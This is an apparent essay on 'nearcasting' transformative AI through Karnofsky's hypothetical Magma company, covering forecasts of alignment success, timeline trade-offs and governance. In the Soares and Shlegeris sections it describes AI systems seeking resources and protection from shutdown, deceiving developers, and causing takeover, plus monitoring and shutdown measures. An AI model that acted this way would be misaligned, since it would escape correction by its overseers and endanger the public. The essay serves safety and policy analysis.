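Karnofsky thought extra effort was most valuable when events could go many different ways, and he emphasised that he wasn't telling anyone to relax. For example, a project that multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 raises a 50% chance to 52.4%, but a 1% chance to only 1.1%. However, a forecaster may say 50% because half of the possible worlds have a 99% chance of success and the other half have a 1% chance. The same project then adds only about 0.1 percentage points. So Lifland and Siegmann could accept that the outcome is very uncertain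 and still expect extra effort to make little difference.

### Why Soares expects failure by default

Soares gives the most detailed reply to the hope of getting lucky. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Karnofsky wrote and Soares reviewed, describes an exchange between them that began in late 2022. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a powerful system is dangerous if it seeks things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or protection from being switched off, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions. They also agreed that pushing AI to do creative, superhuman work, and rewarding it largely for results, would probably produce such a system.

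To find out where they differed, Karnofsky proposed a training method he considered unusually safe. A company builds a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and assumes it gains the ability to do the work of the best alignment researchers. The company then uses about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it imitate a particular researcher. Both men thought a perfect imitation would be safe, so the question was whether the imitation would remain faithful once the research went beyond the training data.

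Soares expected the plan to fail. To predict what a good researcher does when stuck on a new problem, the model has to learn dangerous habits such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and reconsidering what it is ultimately trying to achieve. Without them, it would produce something that looked like research but made no progress, such as analysing the same part of a neural network twice. People show these habits constantly, so the training data contain many examples of them, but far fewer of a decent person refusing a real chance to take over the world. The model can also notice when it is bad at gaining resources and correct itself, but nothing similar corrects a flaw in its scruples.

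Soares was about 85% confident on this point. Karnofsky thought the problem was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods. If his proposed method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, he would consider success by luck a real possibility. If the chance were 10% or less, he would expect success to require a major advance, for example in reading models' internals or in checks and balances.

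Soares makes a strong case that useful research and dangerous habits may be hard to separate. But his confidence depends on a model learning those habits well before it learns reliable restraint, while Karnofsky's hope requires restraint to develop about as fast as the dangerous habits. The thought experiment can't measure how quickly a model learns either.

Their other major disagreement was about jumps in capability. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't, and existing safety properties break. A company could then pass all its early tests and still fail, so success with weaker systems doesn't reassure Soares.

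### What the shared assumptions leave open

Lifland and Siegmann were forecasting the same scenario, which fixed when transformative AI would arrive, how Magma would train it and how long a lead Magma would have. Much of their disagreement concerns alignment by default. If Siegmann set its probability to zero and kept her other inputs, her estimate would fall to about 40%, roughly halfway to Lifland's. Lifland also has a stricter standard for success. He thinks Magma needs a system that people could trust with the whole future, while Siegmann assumed that a system that follows their intentions is enough.

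The nearcast also leaves some relevant facts unspecified. Siegmann said her estimate would change if she knew whether only Magma's staff or many more people would be working on alignment. A nearcaster could settle this by adding an assumption, but settling how hard alignment is that way would mean assuming the answer.

Asking each forecaster for separate estimates with and without a large jump in capability would help. For example, two people might both give Magma a 10% chance of success if there is a jump and 60% if there isn't. If one puts the chance of a jump at 70% and the other at 8%, their overall estimates are 25% and 56%, the same as Lifland's and Siegmann's. The two people would agree about Magma's plan and should discuss the jump instead.

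## Turning a nearcast into decisions for today

A finished nearcast contains advice for Magma, a hypothetical company. To get advice for real people, a planner can imagine Magma's staff in the last year before transformative AI and list what they would wish somebody had prepared. The planner then asks which items take too long to leave until that year and which would still help if the nearcast's assumptions turned out to be wrong. Nobody can do everything on the list, so the planner finally chooses which items to pursue.

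### From a wish list to a choice

Karnofsky ended his deployment analysis with a rough list of this kind. Magma would want extremely strong security, including people who attack its own systems to find weak points. It would want reliable safety tests and legal arrangements for sharing safety information with trusted competitors without publishing it. It would want to know which officials to approach and to expect a fair hearing from them. It would also want IAIA to exist already and to know how to monitor AI projects.

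Some of these things can wait. Magma could write a briefing for officials in a week, but earning their trust would take longer. The latest safe date to start any item is the date Magma will need it minus the time it takes to prepare. If Magma might need a secure data centre in three years and one takes four years to build, the work is already a year late. AI may shorten some of these times, for example by writing software, but it will probably do less to speed up legislation or the growth of trust between rivals.

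The planner then checks whether each action would still be useful under different assumptions. If transformative AI came ten years later than expected, or a government built it, or developers trained it in a new way, strong security would still be useful, but a manual for judges who rate a model's answers might not be. Before he proposed nearcasting, Karnofsky (2021) advised readers in *Call to vigilance* to take "robustly good actions" and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later.

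A planner who accepts only actions that help in every future will never prepare for any particular one, and some preparations are worth making even though they help only if the nearcast is roughly right. Karnofsky later described his own approach as a "playbook" rather than a plan: people try several things that might help and do more of what works, and most of them can reasonably choose what to do based on their abilities.

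### How Shlegeris judged research directions

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, explained in a talk at an effective altruism conference in early 2023 how he used a nearcast to judge research in his field. He borrowed heavily from Karnofsky's deployment analysis. In his scenario, Magma faces a period of one or two years that begins when AI matters little and ends when the world economy is doubling every month or so. He saw his job as making that period go well, and left earlier and later problems to others.

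Shlegeris began with what a sensible company would do without any new research. It would train a model much as Cotra's Magma does, add some of Karnofsky's precautions, such as AI help with checking answers and adversarial training, and keep the model away from jobs in which one bad decision could be catastrophic. He expected much of this to seem obvious when the time came. A research project is therefore valuable only for what it adds beyond what the company would have done anyway.

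He sorted research projects by the reason someone could give for believing that they would improve the plan.

| Kind of research | Why it might improve the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | The technique already works, and a company would use it today | OpenAI's training of models to criticise other models' answers |
| Worst-case techniques | The technique would work whatever future models turn out to be like | Theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
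| Gain of function | Researchers deliberately produce the failures they fear, so that they can study them | Models that deceive people in an experiment |
| Low-hanging fruit | The connection to the plan is loose, but the work is cheap and easy | A method of finding what a model knows that took one student a few months |
| Big if true | The work can't help yet, but success would be extremely useful | Reading and editing a model's internal states |

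Shlegeris was especially enthusiastic about gain-of-function research, although it produces no safety technique itself. In early 2023, researchers had no realistic failures on which to test a simple trick. Once such failures existed, they could try many tricks and keep those that worked, so research on low-hanging fruit would become much more valuable. He expected worst-case and big-if-true research to run out of time as transformative AI approached. He also said that no work on models' internal states had yet produced anything a company could use if it had to align a powerful system within a year.

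Much of this ranking depends on the assumed date. Someone who expected transformative AI to be 30 years away would have less reason to rank research on models' internal states lower because it is unfinished. The ranking also assumes that the scenario occurs, that the company handles alignment sensibly, that its plan resembles the one Shlegeris described, and that technical research is the best way for him to help. He was least comfortable assuming that the company would handle alignment sensibly. If developers are likely to ignore the available techniques, persuading them to use those techniques may be more valuable than inventing better ones.

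He was also unsure whether this planning had improved his work. He guessed that his research in the previous year was perhaps twice as good as it would have been with almost no thought about the future, but said he might have done about as well by just trying to understand neural networks. Shlegeris thought it plausible that within a year he would consider the planning a waste. If planning doubles the value of each hour of research, it is worth doing as long as it takes less than half of a researcher's time, but if it adds only 5%, it has to take less than about a twentieth.

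When he published the talk, Shlegeris added that he regretted its tone. He estimated about a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called it unacceptable for them to impose such a risk on the world. He had come to think that people should perhaps aim to coordinate enough to reduce the risk to 1%, for example by automating research over a decade instead of a year.

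A planner who writes a wish list from inside the scenario will include ways to survive it, but can easily omit ways to avoid it. If the plan carries a 15% risk, a technique that cuts that risk by a tenth lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, while coordination that brings it down to 1% lowers it by 14. Coordination may be far harder to achieve, but the planner should at least put it on the list.

### What Karnofsky advised companies and governments to do

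Karnofsky (2023) addressed a wider audience that same February in *What AI companies can do today to help*. He recommended alignment research, safety standards and much stronger security than companies have a commercial incentive to build. He thought it could easily take years to build secure enough systems, so a company that waited until its models were dangerous would start too late.

Several of his other suggestions prepare a company to give up profit. Shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for withholding a lucrative but dangerous system, so he favoured legal structures that allow directors to put humanity first. He wanted companies to choose investors and employees who would accept a decision to withhold a system, and to warn them that it might come. He wanted companies to discuss in advance when they would stop training stronger models, when they would go to the government,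 and what they would do with AI that could replace most human workers. They could practise on smaller decisions, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough.

He thought public commitments about such decisions should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the situation in enough detail. A non-binding commitment doesn't force a company to follow a bad rule, but it is also easier to abandon just when it becomes a burden.

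Karnofsky also advised companies to avoid unnecessary hype and acceleration, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Slower progress would leave more time for alignment research, standards and security to develop. Hype might help the public understand what is coming, but he expected people to learn that AI is powerful and conclude that their own side should build it first. A better argument against delay is that computing power keeps growing. If transformative AI arrives later, developers may be able to run many more copies at once, and the change may be more sudden. Karnofsky acknowledged that the case for slowing down wasn't clear-cut.

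Karnofsky still wanted careful companies to succeed commercially, since a company that falls far behind can't influence how others use powerful AI. One commenter replied that a company that took the danger seriously would stop its AI research. Karnofsky answered that he saw no reliable way to stop AI worldwide, and that stopping only the careful companies would be worse than doing nothing. He had also disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. That gave readers reason to examine closely his claim that careful companies should keep competing, though it doesn't refute his argument.

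Karnofsky's advice to governments was more hesitant. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), he warned that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also thought they were too inclined to treat AI as a competition between countries. He therefore advised them to avoid premature action, including more research on making AI systems more capable.

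He suggested that governments train and hire people who understood the most serious risks, build relationships with leading researchers, and help companies with information security. Governments could also fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA (the US military's research agency), which together spent more than $10 billion a year. His main concrete suggestion was to gather intelligence on AI in other countries. A government needs to know whether a rival is close to deploying a dangerous system, and learning that none is could prevent a needless race.

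The nearcast seems to recommend founding IAIA immediately, because Magma would badly want an experienced agency and an agency takes years to earn authority. Karnofsky thought that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already, but he opposed pushing for an actual regulator. He preferred to work out how monitoring might function, find ways to judge how dangerous a system is, and train people who could collect information from several companies.

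He doubted that an agency with formal powers would help before people had made more progress on this groundwork, and he wanted governments to keep their options open because people knew so little about the situations ahead. But if Magma appears within two years, a collection of well-designed proposals will be much less useful than an agency with staff and legal powers. If Magma appears much later, an agency founded in haste may be stuck with rules that no longer make sense. A planner choosing between the two approaches has to weigh how much each would help in one case against how much harm it would do in the other.

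### A break-even rule

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two actions. Action A suits a near world, N, in which transformative AI arrives soon. Action B suits a later world, L. The chance of the near world is *p*. Action A removes aN percentage points of catastrophic risk in the near world and aL in the later one, and B removes bN and bL. The expected gains are:

A: *p*aN + (1 − *p*)aL

B: *p*bN + (1 − *p*)bL

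A is better when its advantage in the near world, weighted by probability, is larger than B's advantage in the later world:

*p*(aN − bN) > (1 − *p*)(bL − aL)

Rearranging gives the break-even rule. The funder should choose A if:

*p* > (bL − aL) / ((aN − bN) + (bL − aL))

The rule applies when A does better in the near world and B does better in the later one. If one action does better in both, the funder can choose it without estimating *p*.

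Suppose, using invented numbers, that A removes 2 percentage points of risk in the near world and 0.2 in the later one, while B removes 0.5 in either. A is the better choice if the probability of the near world is above 0.3/(1.5 + 0.3), or about 17%. A funder who gives the near world a 20% chance should therefore choose A, even though the later world is four times as likely, because the wrong choice gives up 1.5 points of risk reduction in the near world and only 0.3 in the later one. At a probability of 10%, A removes an expected 0.38 points and B removes 0.5, so the funder should choose B.

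The threshold rises quickly if A does harm in the later world. If A adds 0.5 points of risk there instead of removing 0.2, the threshold becomes 1/(1.5 + 1), or 40%. If it adds 2 points, the threshold is about 63%. A hastily written law could do this kind of harm, as could a public alarm that makes people ignore the next one. A planner who expects a large negative aL therefore has reason to be cautious about early regulation.

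The funder may also be able to start with A and turn to B later. Suppose this delay halves B's benefit in the later world, from 0.5 to 0.25 points, and the benefits of the two actions add up. Starting with A then yields 0.45 points in the later world, almost as much as starting with B, and the threshold falls to about 3%. If B is worthless unless it starts now, the threshold stays at 17%. So the funder should find out how much a delay would reduce B's benefit before arguing about dates.

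### Whether near worlds deserve extra weight

Karnofsky wanted to give extra weight to scenarios where transformative AI arrives early, because each person's effort would count for more in them. In the break-even rule, his reason implies that aN is large. A planner who also raises *p* because the near world seems important counts the same consideration twice.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor examine the claim in detail in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they present as a rough research note. They define *leverage* as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be right, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

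They accept part of Karnofsky's argument. If automation comes by 2027, fewer people will be working to prevent takeover and the risk of it will probably be higher, so there is more risk to remove. By 2035 or 2045, governments and other funders will have had longer to notice the problem and may deal with it without extra help.

But a problem can be neglected and still be too urgent for newcomers to help with. A new organisation has to hire staff, train them and find something useful to do, and by then the critical period may be over. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on such short notice. In the invented example, if the lack of time cuts A's benefit in the near world from 2 points to 0.8, the threshold rises from 17% to 50%.

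Putting extra weight on near worlds also leads planners to undervalue slow work. A planner who asks only what Magma will want next year will never list a programme that takes 15 years to produce results. Forethought cites outreach to school students, support for junior politicians who may later reach high office, and help for AI safety research in China. Such work can compound, because a researcher trained now can train others. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that rate from 2027 to 2035, they would reach 2.1 to 6 times their starting level.

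If this growth made B worth 2 points in the later world instead of 0.5, the threshold would be about 55% even with A's original benefit. The table shows these cases and the case where both objections apply. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | aN | bN | aL | bL | Choose A if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 17% |
| A does some harm in the later world | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
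| A does serious harm in the later world | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 63% |
| Too little time for A to do much | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Slow work pays off well | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 55% |
| Too little time, and slow work pays off well | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 86% |

So the extra weight is easiest to justify for people who already understand the problem and can start work immediately, and it isn't justified for everyone. Unlike a funder's money, a researcher's time this year can't be saved for 2035. For reducing takeover risk, Forethought concludes that leverage is probably highest if automation is two to ten years away, with direct work mattering most near the start of that range and funding near the end.

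Lack of time may also be less of an obstacle than it was when Karnofsky proposed nearcasting. In his later interview with Wiblin, he said people with many different skills could now start on a great deal of useful, concrete work right away. Someone who doesn't have to spend six months working out what to do has a better chance of helping if transformative AI is built soon.

The rule also treats reducing risk by one percentage point as equally valuable in both worlds. Forethought questions this, because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. It estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Multiplying the later world's gains by 1.3 to 1.5 raises the original threshold from 17% to between 21% and 23%. The objections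 about time and slow work have a much larger effect.

People who want to improve the future, rather than prevent an AI takeover, have more reason to plan for transformative AI arriving late. Their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, and Forethought thinks this is more likely if there is more time to prepare. Forethought therefore expects such work to have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

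Two people who agree on how likely transformative AI is to arrive by any given date can still sensibly prepare for different dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, recommends that staff at leading AI companies and officials in key government posts concentrate on very short timelines, and that high-school students concentrate on longer ones. A student who needs five years of training can do almost nothing if transformative AI arrives in two, however likely that is. Delaney also suggests measuring how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline, which would help people see where another person is most needed.

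## Political and social conditions that nearcasts hold fixed

People can sensibly prepare for different dates, but they also have to guess what politics will be like then. When Magma asks a government for help, the answer will depend on who is in power, what voters are angry about and what foreign rivals are doing. Karnofsky's scenario keeps all of this roughly as it was in 2022.

### What the Magma scenario leaves unchanged

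Karnofsky says his deployment analysis generally leaves the same governments in charge of the same populations and aims for a world in which advanced technology is safe and widely available. He does this to avoid a number of distractions and because he hopes it describes an outcome that many parties could accept, even if few thought it ideal. Their acceptance matters in practice because Magma needs help from governments and rivals, and they are unlikely to help a company that plans to replace them.

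He leaves out other conditions with less explanation. He considers how officials might respond if Magma approached them, but not what voters might force those officials to do. He also doesn't discuss jobs, and his 30% limit on annual growth rules out an economic explosion but still allows mass unemployment. Unemployment in the United States rose from about 5% to 10% between late 2007 and late 2009 and dominated the country's politics for years, although output changed by far less than 30%.

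Governments in the scenario mostly wait for Magma or IAIA to approach them. Karnofsky writes about less cautious actors "around the world" but doesn't discuss the rivalry between the United States and China, so he treats a careless domestic company much like one backed by a hostile state.

In the nearcast, Magma carries out whatever its leaders decide. Real employees might leak a plan they considered reckless, or leave for a competitor if the company waited too long. Investors might replace leaders who refused to release a profitable system. Karnofsky discussed both groups in his later advice to real companies, but they play no part in the nearcast. Magma may merge with a competitor, but no government takes it over at any point.

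Holding seven conditions fixed makes the problem manageable. These are governments and borders, public opinion, jobs, state interest in AI, rivalry between the great powers, staff and investors, and ownership. If each could take only two values, a planner would have 2⁷, or 128, scenarios to work through.

### Why politics changes early

AI can change politics without being transformative. *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* examines the period between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence, and expects three kinds of disruption. AI could displace many white-collar workers, including wealthy and well-connected people in every region, who might demand anything from a crackdown on AI to welfare programmes that the state can't sustain. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, and some might attack before a rival's advantage became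 permanent. Governments might also understand the technology too poorly to respond sensibly, and officials could easily miss the important warnings among the many arriving at once.

That period begins later than Magma's, because human-level AI is roughly what Magma is about to build. But weaker systems can cause milder versions of the same disruption. A model that replaces junior programmers is far from automating science, but those programmers can use their votes to put pressure on legislators. By the time Magma is a year from transformative AI, legislators may have responded to several generations of weaker models, and Magma would have to make its decisions under the laws they passed.

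How much it matters that nearcasts hold politics fixed depends on the speed of takeoff. The essay excludes a rapid intelligence explosion from its argument because there would be little time for a political response. Holding politics fixed would be a fair approximation if the world went from the conditions of 2022 to transformative AI within about a year, but a poor one over a decade. Karnofsky expected the real transition to be slower than the one in his scenario, so on his view politics should change more than the scenario allows.

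A longer lead leaves more time for safety work, which is why it is simply better in the nearcast, but it also leaves more time for political changes that could upset the plan. If there is a 5% chance each month that a government substantially changes what Magma is allowed to do, the chance that this happens at least once is about 26% over a six-month lead (1 − 0.95⁶) and about 71% over a 24-month lead (1 − 0.95²⁴).

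### From an incident to a shorter lead

Suppose Magma is 12 months ahead of its closest domestic rival and 15 months ahead of a foreign one. Another company's AI agent then disables a hospital network for two days, and patients die. The public is alarmed, and the legislature bans the training of larger models for six months while officials write safety rules.

Magma and its domestic rival both stop, so the gap between them stays the same. The foreign rival continues and cuts Magma's lead over it from 15 months to nine, which makes it Magma's closest competitor. Magma may benefit if it can spend the six months on alignment research. But if the law also prevents it from running experiments on its most capable models, it loses part of its lead and gets little safety work done.

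The same incident could have different results. The government might decide that only the state can be trusted with such systems and take over Magma's project. The project's lead would be as long as before, but Magma's leaders would no longer decide how to use it. Or several governments might agree on a ban that also covered the foreign rival, which would give everyone more time. This is close to Karnofsky's hope that a few serious accidents would make companies and regulators more careful. Whether an accident helps depends largely on which developers the new rules cover, and the nearcast leaves that out.

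In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky revisits advice he helped develop in 2023 for companies writing safety policies. Under that advice, a company that kept building stronger models only because its rivals did was supposed to say openly that this was no longer safe and campaign for government action. He now thinks the advice was based on overestimating how much safety tests would show the world about the risks, and how willing policymakers would be to assume AI is dangerous until proven safe.

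Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, a "grey zone", and he expects companies to stay in it for a long time. A company that stopped work there to raise the alarm would probably appear to be raising a false one, although he can imagine circumstances in which stopping would be best.

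This is a serious difficulty for Magma's plan. Evidence that worries Magma's researchers may be far too weak to persuade a government. A public disaster might persuade one at once, but officials would then be responding to the disaster, which might have little to do with the danger that worried Magma. A law written after the hospital incident, for example, might regulate AI in hospitals and ignore systems that deceive their developers.

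### What had changed by late 2026

In 2022, Karnofsky doubted that heavy regulation of AI would be productive at that point. Governments have since become much more interested in regulating AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes growing attention to loss of control among American and European policymakers. It cites California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on advanced AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, the broad category to which Magma's system would belong.

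Other responses have less legal force. The White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and American officials have opened inquiries after incidents involving AI companies' systems. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and employees of AI companies later signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

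Governments have also removed rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training very large models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests. His successor revoked it in January 2025. The order lasted about 15 months, less than the longest lead Karnofsky gives Magma. A company with that lead that had built its plan around the order would have needed a new plan before the lead ran out.

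The assumption that states take little interest in AI has therefore become less realistic, as has the absence of the public and of employees. The assumption about ownership remains more realistic, because private companies still build the leading American systems and make most of the decisions that Magma makes in the nearcast.

### Who does IAIA's work

No single organisation resembles IAIA, but several bodies do parts of its job.

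| IAIA's job | Who comes closest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Track how close each project is to transformative AI | The European Commission, which can demand information about general-purpose models | A reliable view of projects that don't serve the EU market |
| Test systems for dangerous abilities | The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Power to insist on a test, since both rely largely on companies' cooperation |
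| Spread safety methods and evidence | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support | A neutral body that also has access to companies' confidential findings |
| Help rival developers agree to slow down | Nobody | A trusted broker that can check whether both sides comply |
| Recommend a worldwide stop that governments would follow by default | Nobody | The necessary authority, and any agreement on when to use it |

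Companies fill some of these gaps themselves, as Anthropic (2026) does with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but a company can't be the neutral party in its own negotiations.

The last two gaps affect Magma's plan most. Without IAIA to help broker a deal, Magma and a cautious rival would have to inspect each other. Karnofsky suggested that one way to do this might be to build chips that let outsiders monitor their use or even shut them down. Each company could give the other access, somewhat as members of the Treaty on Open Skies let one another fly observation aircraft over their territory. He called part of this idea speculative, and a company would have to trust its rival a great deal before giving it the power to shut down its data centres.

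Anyone who reuses the 2022 plan should replace each mention of IAIA with the name of a real body. If no existing body has the powers a step requires, the planner has to remove that step or add creating such a body to the list of current tasks.

### Making the political response the variable

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI start from politics instead. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and use these scenarios to organise about 400 research questions.

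In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them. In the *US National Project*, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under limited regulation. In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries slow one another down by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate four kinds of risk in each scenario.

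| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt and think that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. The low ratings for a halt also depend on countries managing to enforce one, which they say would be difficult. Someone more optimistic about alignment might give the national project a much better rating for loss of control and still agree that it raises the risk of war.

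Magma operates in something close to the Light-Touch scenario, with IAIA added. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how that scenario could remain stable, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. If they are right, the nearcast's political background is the least likely of the four scenarios to last until Magma has to decide.

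Changing the political assumptions can also reverse a piece of advice. Strong security seems to be one of the safest recommendations in the nearcast, but in the Threat of Sabotage scenario it has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model and weak enough for rival states to see how far the project has got and interfere with it. If Magma made its data centres impenetrable, a rival state could no longer count on being able to stop the project later and might act immediately. The advice may still be right, but Magma would have to pair better security with another way to show rivals what it was doing.

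*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, also varies political conditions, but it assumes favourable ones. *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a wish list, which starts on a dangerous path much like the one in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and then gives America extra foresight and determination. This helps readers see what good political decisions might achieve, but a company also needs a plan in case nobody makes those decisions.

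### How a rival state might respond

Suppose a government learns that a rival country will probably be able to deploy transformative AI within two years. It could accept this, try to negotiate an agreement beforehand, or threaten the project.

Acceptance avoids an immediate conflict but lets the rival decide how safe the system has to be and what to use it for. It has happened before, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. But great powers don't usually stay calm when a rival is about to gain a large advantage.

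An agreement would have to cover at least how safe a system must be before anyone deploys it and what the system may be used for. Safety may be the easier subject, because almost nobody wants AI that escapes human control. Among the possible uses, medical research would probably be acceptable to everyone, but research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons, and even a system for deflecting asteroids would have military uses. Karnofsky's goal of safe, widely available technology largely avoids negotiating over uses, but real governments might insist on doing so before they let anyone deploy.

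Each side would also have to check that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and interview researchers. Nobody knows whether this would reassure both sides enough, since a data centre can run a forbidden project alongside many permitted ones.

Threats can begin with sanctions and escalate to sabotage or military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all of these. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement that limited the programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but sabotage only delayed the work. Against a nuclear-armed state, the risk of escalation would be far greater. An agreement may therefore be the least bad choice, although it also takes the most time to prepare.

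Magma's lead in the nearcast depends only on when somebody else could deploy a comparable system. But a foreign state could cut the power to Magma's data centres or impose sanctions on its suppliers without having such a system. Magma might be two years ahead of every competitor and still have only a few months before a frightened government acts. A nearcast that includes rival states needs a separate estimate of how long they would tolerate the project.

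### If the government runs the project

A government might also decide to build transformative AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its control, but takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of important materials and require companies to accept national defence contracts. It could direct the necessary chips to its own project, which would in effect stop large training runs elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend.

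Magma's leaders could no longer decide on their own to pause, so Hastings-Woodhouse has to specify who could. She proposes a board of technical experts to which Congress gives binding authority over major decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having someone else present their case. Unlike the Magma nearcast, she assumes that people inside the project will disagree.

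She also considers how quickly bad news would reach senior decision-makers. Her example is CRITIC, the US government's system for carrying urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An AI project could use a similar system if a model unexpectedly showed a dangerous ability. A separate division would track foreign projects and prepare for threats of attack, model theft and attempts by insiders to seize power.

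These measures address some questions that don't arise for Magma, but they also depend on politics. Congress could repeal the board's powers, or a president could ignore its advice and dare Congress to object. A government project would also end the commercial race at home, but it could intensify the race abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a careless central project could damage national security more than leaving AI in private hands would.

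### How far Karnofsky relaxed the assumption

Karnofsky always intended to relax his simplifications later. Starting with them is a reasonable way to avoid 128 half-finished plans, but only if somebody does relax them later, which the series partly did.

The largest political change is IAIA, which did not exist in 2022. Karnofsky also discussed governments suppressing dangerous AI by force, and a final phase in which several powers might compete to dominate the world. In a later post for general readers, he described how regulation might develop. Researchers would first agree on tests for dangerous systems, and leading companies would promise not to deploy anything that failed them. New companies would find it harder to attract staff and investors unless they made the same promise. Eventually, governments would put the tests into laws and treaties, and watch for secret projects much as the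 United States watches for signs of nuclear weapons programmes.

In most of these examples, cautious people push for political change and get the change they want. His warning that a government might rush to deploy AI first is an exception, but he doesn't work through that case. The series also doesn't cover what Magma should do if the legislature banned its next training run, the army took over its offices, or half its safety team resigned. Working through those cases would show which parts of the advice depend on Magma being free to follow it.

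His account of company safety policies comes closer to planning for different levels of political support. He hoped in 2023 that if political support for reducing AI risks became strong, the voluntary policies would serve as a minimum for regulation. If support stayed weak, they might be the best protection available. A nearcaster could do the same for each of Magma's precautions by writing down what it would achieve with and without government action.

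## Whether a nearcast is a conditional analysis or a prediction

The Magma nearcast assumes that governments, jobs, public opinion and great-power rivalry will all stay roughly as they were in 2022 until somebody builds transformative AI, which few people would expect. That makes it a bad prediction, if Karnofsky meant it as one. But if he was working out what would follow from those assumptions, his advice can be right even if they never hold, just as an evacuation plan can be good even if the building never catches fire.

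### Evidence for each reading

Karnofsky's wording mostly supports the conditional reading. He defines nearcasting with an "if", uses the present tense without implying confidence, and expects reality to differ from his scenario, especially in the speed of takeoff. He later told a story about how such a scenario could end in catastrophe. He made it concrete so that readers could picture it, and warned that the details were very unlikely to match the future.

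However, his reasons for choosing this scenario are partly claims about the world. He called worlds in which transformative AI comes early arguably the "highest-stakes" ones. He also wrote that its arrival within ten years didn't seem out of the question, which made it especially urgent to think about how that might happen. These reasons wouldn't matter if the chance were one in a billion, and asking a company to spend years preparing for the scenario implies a belief that its chance isn't negligible.

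The Magma nearcast is therefore best read as a conditional analysis with a weak prediction attached, that something close enough to the scenario is likely enough to be worth preparing for. The break-even rule is one way to work out how likely that has to be. The prediction needs its own evidence, because even a careful analysis of what Magma should do doesn't show when Magma will exist. A nearcaster also has to keep to one reading, because it would be unfair to call the scenario a mere hypothetical when somebody doubts the date and then present it as a warning when asking for money.

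### The scenario, the plan and the value of acting

Lifland's 25% chance of success for Magma applies only if the nearcast's assumptions hold. Let *P*(A) be the probability that they all do, and *P*(S|A) the probability of success in that case. The overall chance of success is:

*P*(S) = *P*(A) × *P*(S|A) + (1 − *P*(A)) × *P*(S|not A)

Lifland's figure is *P*(S|A), so it leaves *P*(A) and *P*(S|not A) open.

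The value of acting on the plan is different again, because it depends on how much the plan changes the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assumptions have an 8% chance of holding. If they hold, preparing raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and if they don't, the same preparation still raises it by 1 point. The expected gain is:

0.08 × 5 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.32 points

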